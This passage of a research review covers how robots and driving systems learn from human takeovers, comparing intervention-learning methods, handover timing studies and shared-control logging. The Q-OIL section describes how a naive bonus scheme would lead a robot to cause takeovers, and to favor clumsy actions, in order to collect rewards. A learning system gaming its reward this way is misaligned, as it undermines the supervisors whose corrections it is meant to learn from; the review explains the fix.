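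The benefit was smaller elsewhere. At a roundabout, LfDI failed in 24% of runs and HG-DAgger in 36%. At an intersection, the rates were 40% and 45%. The highway policy had learned from over 2,200 interventions, more than in any other test, and a supervisor may not want to rate so many. People may also rate them badly, since a driver who never saw the first mistake can't take it into account. Zhu and colleagues expect supervisors to know in hindsight how late they were, but in the video-clip experiment by Lu, Coster and de Winter, people's sense of whether they had had enough time was a poor indicator of how well they had understood the scene.

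LfDI allows for lateness by assuming that the correction is otherwise right. It gives every human action a cost of zero, and it gives randomly altered versions of those actions a cost equal to the size of the change. If a driver who has just taken over turns the wheel 7.5 degrees when 5 would be best, LfDI would learn that 7.5 degrees has a cost of zero and 5 degrees has a cost of 2.5. The policy would then learn to overshoot both from these costs and from imitating the driver directly. Developers can't just leave this part out, because without it the policy failed in 99% of runs.

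### Treating corrections as hints

If a robot can practise safely, it can try something similar to a correction and keep it only if it works, so the correction doesn't have to be good. Teegavarapu and colleagues built their method, Q-OIL, on this idea after finding that people's corrections scored worse than their demonstrations.

The robot earns a reward of 1 for completing its task. Q-OIL adds a small bonus, b, for every action that a person takes during a correction. This encourages the robot to copy these actions, but if they don't help complete the task, the task reward should eventually outweigh the bonus.

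With an ordinary value function, this would backfire. Suppose that b is 0.1, a correction lasts 20 steps, and a reward loses 1% of its value for each step the robot has to wait for it. At the moment of takeover, the coming bonuses are worth

0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁹) ≈ 1.8

This is more than the robot's reward for completing the task. The value function would pass most of this amount back to the action before the takeover, so the mistake that made the person step in would have a higher value than success, and the robot would learn to cause takeovers.

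Q-OIL prevents this with two value functions, or critics. Their training targets are

Q_task(s, a) → r + γ·Q_task(s′, a′)

Q_opt(s, a) → r + bonus + γ·Q_task(s′, a′)

where r is the task reward, γ is 0.99 in this example, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The policy follows Q_opt, but both critics use Q_task to look ahead, and Q_task never includes a bonus. The person's action therefore gains 0.1, while the mistake before it gains nothing. In simulation, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, whereas a version with one critic got worse as the bonus grew.

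On three tasks with a real robot arm, Q-OIL's success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. Two harder tasks with a two-armed robot show the bonus's effect more clearly, because the alternative was the same method without the bonus. Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of 30 attempts, while the alternative never did. It also poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70% of 10 attempts, compared with 30% for the alternative. With Q-OIL, the person had control for 18% of the training time instead of 25% in the bottle task, and 11% instead of 24% in the coffee bean task.

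The bonus is the same for the first second of a correction as for the tenth. If the robot is fairly close to finishing, with a value of 0.8, a clumsy action that wastes ten steps lowers the value by only about 0.08. A bonus of 0.1 would outweigh that loss, so the policy would favor the clumsy action while the bonus lasted. Teegavarapu and colleagues expect the bonus to fade as takeovers become a smaller share of the data, but it may fade slowly in states where the robot has rarely tried other actions.

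Q-OIL also needs a setting where failure does little harm. A robot can drop a pen hundreds of times, but a car can safely try out different responses next to a concrete barrier only in a simulator.

### Modelling the person

Some methods interpret takeovers using a model of how people take over. MILE, by Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), models the decision to step in. As Teegavarapu and colleagues describe it, the model calculates the probability of intervening from what the person would do and what they believe about the robot. Such a model can also learn from moments without a takeover, since the lack of one is informative if the person would probably have objected to a mistake.

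A model like this is only useful if it describes people correctly. Many of these models treat a correction as a reaction to the robot's latest action, but the Q-OIL study suggests that people respond to stalled progress. Wang and colleagues used the timing of a correction to help infer which goal the person had in mind. Timing helped most when people stepped in early, but many people in their data did not.

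The choice of supervisor model can even change which learning method seems best. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six methods by how well they worked with four human supervisors, then repeated the test with simulated ones. A simulated supervisor that stepped in when progress stalled produced the same ranking as the humans, while one that reacted to single bad actions made HG-DAgger look better than it was. But even the more realistic supervisor corrected the robot with a policy of the same mediocre quality throughout, so it can't be used to test how well a method copes with corrections that are poor for the first few seconds and then improve.

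A method for cars comes closer to modelling the takeover itself. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) assumes that drivers react late and then overreact. The system controls the car's speed and adjusts its plan for a particular road each time the driver uses a pedal. Before learning from the driver's input, it changes that input in two ways.

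To allow for lateness, the system extends the correction backwards by half its length, up to 3 seconds of driving. If the driver accelerates between 200 and 300 metres along the road, the adjusted correction starts at 150 metres, which is 2 seconds earlier at 90 km/h. To allow for overreaction, the system averages the driver's speed with the speed it had planned. If it had planned 80 km/h and the driver chose 90, it will plan for 85 next time. A driver who still wants to go faster can intervene again, and the plan will move closer to 90.

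Forty-three people tried this in a simulator. Their average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5, and the share of driving time they spent intervening fell from 55% to 23%. But everyone drove with the ordinary system first, so practice may have contributed. Schwager and colleagues did not test a system that copied the driver's pedal use unchanged, so the results don't show that the two adjustments helped. The largest drop was in changes to the target speed, which drivers made with a lever and the system simply remembered. Some drivers also found it hard to undo accidental corrections.

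The system makes the same two adjustments for everyone. A more ambitious method would estimate each person's bias, as Reddy and colleagues did for players of Lunar Lander by giving them tasks with known goals. A developer could stage takeovers in a simulator where the best action is known, measure each supervisor's error at each second after the takeover, and subtract that error from their real corrections. For steering, the estimate would have to account for changes in speed, because the direction of the drivers' errors at Stanford depended on how the car's response had changed.

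### Dropping the first seconds

The simplest remedy is to leave the first seconds of each correction out of the training data, or to give them less weight. This requires no value function, ratings or theory of how people behave. However, nobody seems to have published a direct comparison between a policy trained on whole corrections and one trained on the same corrections without their first seconds.

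In the closest experiment, from ROVE, the whiteboard policy succeeded less often when the operator's hesitant first movements were counted as part of the recovery. Counting them this way changed how the value function rated those moments, not which actions the policy learned from. ROVE concludes that it is safer to mark the start of the recovery slightly too late than too early, since a late start only loses some useful recovery actions, while an early one causes fumbling to be rated as recovery.

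For a method that copies actions, losing those recovery actions could be the greater danger. *RaC*, a 2025 paper on robot learning, distinguishes recovery, in which the person gets the robot out of trouble, from carrying on with the task, and reports ratios of 1:3 and 1:10 between the two in conventional intervention data. In a 20-second intervention, recovery would take 5 seconds at the first ratio and less than 2 at the second. If recovery comes first, cutting the first 3 seconds would remove 60% of it in one case and all of it in the other. The policy would then learn how to carry on with a task from a position it hasn't learned to reach.

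Similarly, if a developer had cut the first several seconds of the February correction on Highway 101, the remaining data might have shown only a car driving normally in its lane.

Giving the first seconds less weight is probably better than dropping them. Suppose again that unsettled drivers turn 2.5 degrees too far and that they contribute a share p of the recordings in some state. If each of their actions has weight w and every other action has weight 1, their effective share becomes

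p′ = w·p / (w·p + 1 − p)

With p = 0.5 and w = 0.1, p′ is 0.09, and the policy's error falls from 1.25 degrees to about 0.23. If all the recordings in a state come from unsettled drivers, p′ stays at 1 whatever the weight, so the policy still learns their imperfect way out of that state. The low weight therefore matters most in states that also have better recordings. In practice, a neural network may fit low-weight states less closely, so a very small weight could have much the same effect as deleting the recordings.

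Developers would also have to decide how long the initial period after a takeover lasts. Estimates of stabilisation time vary so widely that any fixed limit would discard good driving by some people and keep poor driving by others. ROVE instead ends the period when the operator starts to make lasting progress. A similar rule for cars could end it when the steering settles, but the calm first seconds seen in the Leeds simulator suggest that this rule might end the period too early.

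Neither trimming nor weighting would remove the effects of an uninformed choice. A driver who brakes in the first second because they have not checked the next lane may still be braking in the fifth. If a developer cuts the first 3 seconds, the log still contains the braking beside an empty lane, but not the takeover just before it. Reward inference could then wrongly treat the braking as a considered preference. To reduce this risk, the system should at least record how long the person had been in control when the manoeuvre began.

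A direct test on robots would take fairly little work, because it could use existing recordings. Ai and colleagues, for example, already label every moment in their logs by whether a person was in control. Researchers could train one policy on whole corrections, a second on corrections without their first 3 seconds, and a third on corrections with 3 seconds removed from later on. The third policy would show whether any change came from losing the start of the corrections or from having less data.

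## Which handover procedures should yield better corrections?

A developer can change how people take over instead of compensating for poor corrections during training. The most promising procedures let people look around, take hold of the controls and feel how the machine responds before the recorded correction begins. Most of the driving experiments on these procedures measured safety or steadiness, and only the robot studies trained a policy on the resulting data.

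### Earlier requests and two-stage warnings

Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, tested how much an earlier takeover request helps. On a track near Gothenburg, 48 Volvo employees followed another car for 30 minutes, until that car changed lanes and revealed a stationary dummy car about 3 seconds ahead. Thirty-three of them read or used their phones while their own car seemed to drive itself. It signalled them to take over either 18 or 9 seconds before they would reach the dummy. The other 15 steered throughout, with adaptive cruise control managing their speed.

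People prepared at about the same pace whether the request came early or late. They had a hand on the wheel after 2.7 seconds on average, and they switched the automation off 5.0 seconds after an early request and 4.4 seconds after a late one. An early request therefore left them more time to look at the road.

| | Early request | Late request | Steered throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the dummy before the car ahead moved away | 75% | 35% | 100% |
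| Time left before the dummy when they began to steer | 3.2 s | 2.5 s | 2.8 s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.5 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | 2.1 m/s² |

Nobody crashed, which is mainly a good result for safety, but the last column also helps in judging corrections. Compared with drivers who had steered throughout, people swerved about 20% harder after a late request and nearly 30% more gently after an early one. With enough preparation, a correction can be at least as smooth as ordinary driving. Part of the benefit may come from the warning the request gave, which drivers who steered throughout did not get. The track layout also favoured the early request. The dummy was briefly visible between about 11 and 8 seconds before the car reached it, and the late request came at 9 seconds, when the dummy was about to disappear from view.

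An early request can prevent a late start and give people time to understand the scene, but only if the system can predict that it will need help, for example before roadworks or at the edge of its map. It doesn't help with errors the system fails to detect, which are often the ones a developer most wants to correct. Also, a driver who takes over 13 seconds before a hazard can avoid it from an easy position, so the policy learns little from the log about escaping from a difficult one.

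A two-stage warning gives people time to prepare before they have to act. In *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* (2021), Zhang, Zeng and colleagues had 32 people play Tetris on a phone while a simulated car drove itself at 100 km/h. A recorded voice told them to pay attention and then, 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds later, to take over. The second message always came 7 seconds before an obstacle.

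With a 5-second gap between the two messages, drivers had a hand on the wheel after 3.6 seconds on average, before the second message came, and then steered or braked within 1.2 seconds of it. With a 3-second gap, the average driver was still reaching for the wheel when the second message came, and responded to it after 1.5 seconds. Drivers responded just as slowly with a 9-second gap, perhaps because their attention had wandered. They also rated their situation awareness lowest after the 3-second gap.

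The researchers recommend 5 seconds, but the road was empty apart from the obstacle, and people in busy traffic would probably need longer. Peak acceleration during the manoeuvre was about the same for every gap, so the experiment gives no evidence that better preparation made the driving smoother. The advantage for training is that recording can start at the second message, so the correction leaves out the seconds people spend putting down a phone and finding the wheel.

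Even a very long warning may not steady people's steering. In *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, Pampel, Large and colleagues gave 16 drivers either 5 or 50 seconds' notice as a simulated traffic jam cleared. The drivers could not take control early, so the researchers knew exactly how long each of them had to prepare. After 50 seconds' notice, people sped up sooner, averaging 63.9 miles per hour over the next minute instead of 60.7, which suggests that they better understood what the traffic was doing.

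Their lane-keeping did not improve in the same way. Drivers who had been free to watch the road varied more in lane position during the first 5 seconds than during the next 5, however much notice they had received. Drivers who had been playing a game showed no clear change. Pampel and colleagues suggest that the game kept drivers alert, or that drivers without it had turned the wheel to try to switch the automation off. If the second explanation is right, a log would contain steering unrelated to the road.

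A clearer takeover signal can keep people safer when there is little time, but it seems to help their steering less. In *Actions Speak Louder*, Mok, Johns and colleagues built a steering wheel whose handles fold away while the car drives itself and swing out when the driver has to take over. They tested it in a simulator on 56 people, who regained control 2 or 5 seconds before a bend where pylons closed one lane. Five of the 28 drivers whose handles did not move took the whole car past the pylons, compared with none of the 28 whose handles did.

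However, the steering angle varied about as much whether or not the wheel's handles moved. When they did not move, the angle's standard deviation was 38 degrees with 2 seconds' notice and 10 degrees with 5 seconds' notice. An imitation learner copies the steering, so three more seconds of notice would have improved the training data far more than the moving handles did.

### Handing over the steering gradually

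A car can also use shared control, in which the driver and the automation turn the same wheel and the automation's force fades as the driver takes over. This lets the driver feel the steering while still getting help. The main aim is to reduce unsteady control, but a slow transfer also gives people longer to look around.

Who starts the takeover seems to matter. Maggi, Romano and Carsten (2020), in *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving*, tested 16 people in a simulator. In some trials a recorded voice asked them to take over, and in others they started the takeover themselves after 280 searches on a laptop. The car then either gave them full control of the steering at once or kept helping for 2, 7 or 15 seconds. Some of this help was strong enough to hold the car in its lane, and some was weaker.

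When the automation was holding the lane strongly, drivers who had started the takeover themselves applied 46% more steering force than drivers who had been asked to take over. With weak or no assistance, the difference was small and not significant. Maggi and colleagues conclude that the automation should keep a large share of control only if it started the transition, because keeping that much when the driver started it harms performance and comfort. The extra force suggests a struggle over the wheel, but comfort ratings did not differ significantly. These drivers took over because they had finished their searches, not because they objected to what the car was doing. A driver who takes over because the car is heading for a barrier would probably struggle more.

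When strong help ended abruptly, half of the drivers who had been asked to take over kept their lane less steadily, perhaps because the help had misled them into thinking the car was still in charge. Reducing the help in stages lessened this problem. Longer transitions also helped when drivers had to change lanes with another car in their blind spot. The crash rate was 50% lower after a 15-second transition than after a 2-second one, though the single screen made the other car unusually hard to see.

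The best result for gradual transfer comes from a real vehicle. *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of handing over the wheel to 26 people at 36 km/h. In the simpler one, the automation's force faded at a fixed rate. In the other, the car estimated how well the driver was coping, guided the wheel firmly at first, and made only slight corrections once the driver had improved. With the second method, drivers first steered stably 4.4 seconds after the request, compared with 8.0 seconds with the first, and their steering varied less from person to person.

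This is less useful for training than it sounds, because the car helped produce the steering that the researchers measured. Some of the stability and similarity between drivers may have come from the automation. Lv and colleagues also tested only routine lane-keeping and lane changes, where the automation's plan was sound. Drivers who make a correction have usually taken over because the plan is wrong, so the guidance would pull their steering towards the error.

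### What shared control does to a log

Under shared control, the wheel angle in the log is a blend of two intentions. Suppose the automation has a share α of the control and wants a steering angle m, while the driver wants h. In a simple model, the wheel turns to

u = α·m + (1 − α)·h

Suppose the automation commands a steering angle of 6 degrees towards a barrier, as on Highway 101, while the driver wants 4 degrees away from it. If they share control equally, the logged angle is u = 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 4 = −1, where negative means towards the barrier. As the automation's share falls to a quarter and then to zero, the angle becomes 1.5 and then 4 degrees, although the driver wanted 4 degrees throughout. A policy that imitates this log would learn to steer gently towards the barrier before steering away.

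If the log also contains m and α, a developer can calculate what the driver wanted:

h = (u − α·m) / (1 − α)

Here that gives (−1 + 3) / 0.5 = 4 degrees. The calculation becomes unreliable when the automation has most of the control, because it multiplies any measurement error by 1 / (1 − α), which is ten when α is 0.9. Real cars also combine forces rather than angles, and drivers push harder when they feel resistance, so the recovered value may differ from what the driver would have done alone. For training data, it is safer to give drivers full control immediately when they initiate the takeover, and to exclude the seconds of shared control when the car initiates it.

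### Matched controls and small adjustments to robots

Robot operators can avoid some unsteady control if their equipment already matches the robot's position when they take over. In Tang and Zhi's AutoIntervene system, the policy sends the same commands to the robot and the operator's control arms, so the arms mirror the robot.

Every correction in the experiment used matched arms, so the results don't show how much the matching contributed. The clearest measurement of the problem that matching solves is still the jump in a robot hand's fingers when control switches directly to a glove. A steering wheel that the automation physically turns is already matched, so matching would help drivers only in cars where the wheel stays still or folds away.

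A more radical option is to correct the robot without taking over. In *Compliant Residual DAgger*, the person holds a handle mounted near the robot's gripper and pushes the arm while its policy continues to run. The controller makes the arm behave like a spring with a stiffness of about 1,000 newtons per metre, so a push of 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, moves it by about a centimetre. The person can feel the motion the policy commands and adds only the correction.

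The system avoids the blending problem by recording the policy's command and the person's adjustment separately. It also records the forces on the gripper, because the arm may press on a book differently when somebody is pushing it, even if its position is the same. A small second policy learns the adjustments and adds them to the original policy's commands. It learns an adjustment of zero where the person made no correction.

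In this research, training on 50 recorded episodes of correction raised success rates by more than 50 percentage points on two tasks, flipping books upright on a shelf and fitting a belt around pulleys. The researchers also trained more often on the moments just after each correction began, rather than giving them less weight, because these moments show where the policy was going wrong and how to fix it. They report that their training choices, including this one, improved the results. This suggests that the start of a correction can be its most valuable part if the person does not first have to find the controls or match the robot's pose.

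However, small adjustments aren't enough when a robot is reaching for the wrong object. The person then has to overpower the policy or take over completely. The method also requires somebody to stand beside the robot with a hand on it. It does little to help people who don't understand the situation, although somebody holding the arm is presumably paying attention.

### Letting the system decide when to ask

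In a robot-gated method, the system requests a correction, so the person does not have to notice the error. This can remove much of the intervention delay, but the person may be busy when the request comes.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, treat each change of control as a cost, partly because people need time to understand the situation. They express the total burden on the person as

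B = L·C + D

where C is the number of times control changes hands, L is the time each change takes, and D is the time the person spends acting. Ten corrections of two actions each cost 20L + 20, because control changes hands twice per correction. Two corrections of ten actions cost only 4L + 20.

Longer corrections also contain a smaller share of unsettled control from just after the takeover, but if there are fewer of them, they cover fewer of the situations in which the policy fails.

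LazyDAgger limits switching by using separate thresholds for taking and returning control. It predicts how much the robot's next action would differ from the person's, and gives the person control when the predicted difference exceeds a threshold. It returns control to the robot only when the actual difference falls below a second, lower threshold. Suppose the difference is 0.58, 0.62, 0.59 and then 0.61. With a single threshold of 0.6, control would change hands three times. If the robot regained control only when the difference fell below 0.3, control would change hands once.

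In tests with simulated and real robots, LazyDAgger needed about 60% fewer changes of control than an earlier method with one threshold. The simulated robots learned from a program instead of a person, and the method assumes that the robot can pause during a change of control. A robot folding cloth can wait for the operator to look at the table, but a car on a motorway can't wait for its driver, so it would have to request a takeover early.

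Later methods changed when the AI asks a person for help. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) asks when a situation is unfamiliar or risky, within a limit on how often it can ask. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) argue that unfamiliarity poorly predicts when people would step in. In one of their simulated drives, the car in front turned suddenly, but the measure of uncertainty did not change.

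The AIM method trains a function to predict whether an expert would intervene. The function learns to output −1 for actions the expert took and +1 for robot actions that clearly differ from the expert's. The robot asks for help when its planned action scores in roughly the top 5% of the values for situations it has met on its own. As its policy improves, fewer of its actions differ from the expert's, so it asks for help less often.

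In a driving simulator, AIM's policy completed 82% of test drives, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger, 61% for HG-DAgger and 84% for the expert. Each method could use 2,000 steps of the expert's time. For HG-DAgger, this included time spent watching the policy drive, so its policy learned from about 900 expert actions, while AIM's learned from about 1,900. The comparison is fair only if waiting for a request doesn't burden the expert.

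The expert was a trained policy, so it had none of the delay or fumbled first movements that a person might have when taking over. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a correct expert and did not test people. Their results show that a system can learn good times to ask, but not that a person would give a good correction when asked.

AutoIntervene, by contrast, has worked with human operators. It compares the robot's observations and planned actions with a memory of successful runs, and hands control to the operator if the similarity is too low on two checks in a row. While the operator works, the policy keeps generating actions, but the robot doesn't carry them out. The policy regains control after two of these actions in a row are acceptable.

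Tang and Zhi set the thresholds by scoring demonstrations held out of training. The robot keeps control unless its scores are as poor as the worst 5% of these demonstrations. To regain control, it must score better than the worst 30%. This gap prevents a small fluctuation from immediately reversing a switch.

After two rounds of corrections, policies trained with the automatic method succeeded 80.0% of the time on average, compared with 68.6% when operators chose when to take over and hand back. The automatic method took 123 seconds of the operators' time per task instead of 180, and gave better results on five of the seven tasks. This is good evidence that automatic requests can produce valuable training data. But the experiment did not measure how good the operators' first movements were after a request, so better timing or shorter corrections could account for the whole gain.

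In a separate test, the robot had to open a box, which the researchers moved 5 centimetres in ten runs and left in place in ten others. AutoIntervene called the operator in all ten runs with a moved box and in none with an unmoved box. An adapted version of LazyDAgger called the operator in only four of the runs with a moved box and interrupted eight with an unmoved box. A method with a single threshold for unfamiliar views interrupted nine of the runs with an unmoved box, and often took control from the robot again just after returning it. These results come from one task, so AutoIntervene may be less reliable on others.

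### When to hand back and what to record

A person who hands back too early may have to take over again a few seconds later, with another unsettled start. Agreement between the person and the policy is a reasonable condition for returning control, but it has to last, because a weaving driver may briefly pass through the angle the policy would have chosen. AutoIntervene checks 30 times per second while the operator is in control, so it can find two acceptable proposals in less than a tenth of a second. That suits a robot arm, but the steering corrections studied at Leeds took 1.7 to 3.3 seconds per left-right cycle, so a car should probably wait for several seconds of agreement.

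Holding control for longer also adds actions that the policy could already manage, a problem Tang and Zhi raise about operators who hand back late. A developer can avoid most of this problem by marking the point where control has settled and treating what follows as ordinary demonstration. In *Compliant Residual DAgger*, a button on the handle records when each correction starts and ends, and the person could easily add a third mark when they feel settled. Since some drivers don't notice that they are driving badly, a measure of steering or lane position should confirm that control has settled.

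People can also supply information that the log lacks. In LfDI, they already report how late they were. A supervisor could also say what they had seen before they acted and whether they would do the same again. The Porsche drivers described earlier recorded voice notes about what they would have preferred. These accounts should help most with choices made on incomplete information, because the log alone doesn't show that a driver braked without knowing that the next lane was empty. The answers may be unreliable, since people can forget what they saw or defend what they did, and nobody seems to have tested whether they improve a trained system.

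The most thorough remedy would be to record a new demonstration from the position where the person took over. On this second attempt, the person would know the situation and have time to prepare. Unlike the new demonstrations in the *Compliant Residual DAgger* comparison, this one would start where the policy went wrong, so the policy would still learn about a position it reaches by mistake. In principle, this addresses all three faults.

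Returning to an earlier moment is easiest in a simulator, which can restore a saved state exactly. A robot arm can return to its recorded pose, but somebody has to put the objects back. On a road, the other cars will have gone, so the developer would need to rebuild the scene in a simulator or on a track. People may also act differently once they know what is coming. For example, a driver who knows that a lorry will pull out may slow down before there is any visible reason to, and a policy can't learn to do that from its camera images.

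### A recording procedure for one takeover

The following procedure combines these ideas for a test driver who is supervising a car at 65 miles per hour. The car starts to drift towards the barrier at an exit, and the driver takes over 2 seconds later. No study has tested the whole procedure. The times and weights are illustrative, and any step that doesn't mention an existing method is an inference from the evidence.

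1. Before switching on the automation, the driver spends a few minutes driving manually at motorway speed to get used to the steering. The car records its speed and the road conditions, so that a developer can later see whether these had changed by the takeover.
2. While the automation drives, the car stores the last 30 seconds of sensor data, the policy's planned actions and a video of the driver's eyes and hands.
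3. When the driver turns the wheel, the car gives them full control immediately. It records the first pressure on the wheel as well as the moment when the automation switches off, because many drivers begin to act before the switch-off. The policy continues to propose actions without affecting the car, as in AutoIntervene.
4. The driver steers away from the barrier and continues to drive for at least 30 seconds. The software marks control as settled once steering, lane position and glances have stayed within that driver's normal range for 5 seconds. In this example, that happens 14 seconds after the takeover.
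5. The driver presses a button to hand back control. The car accepts only if the policy's proposals have agreed with the driver's steering for several seconds.
6. At the next stop, the driver rates how late the takeover was, as in LfDI. They also say that they had not checked the lane to their left and would have braked less if they had known it was empty.
7. Later, the developer rebuilds the scene in a simulator. The driver warms up at 65 miles per hour, studies the frozen scene, and then records three demonstrations from the position and speed at which they took over.
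8. The developer marks the 2 seconds before the takeover as bad driving by the policy. The first 14 seconds of the correction enter the training set at a low weight, the settled driving counts as ordinary demonstration, and the three new demonstrations get full weight. If these closely match the start of the correction, the developer can raise its weight too.
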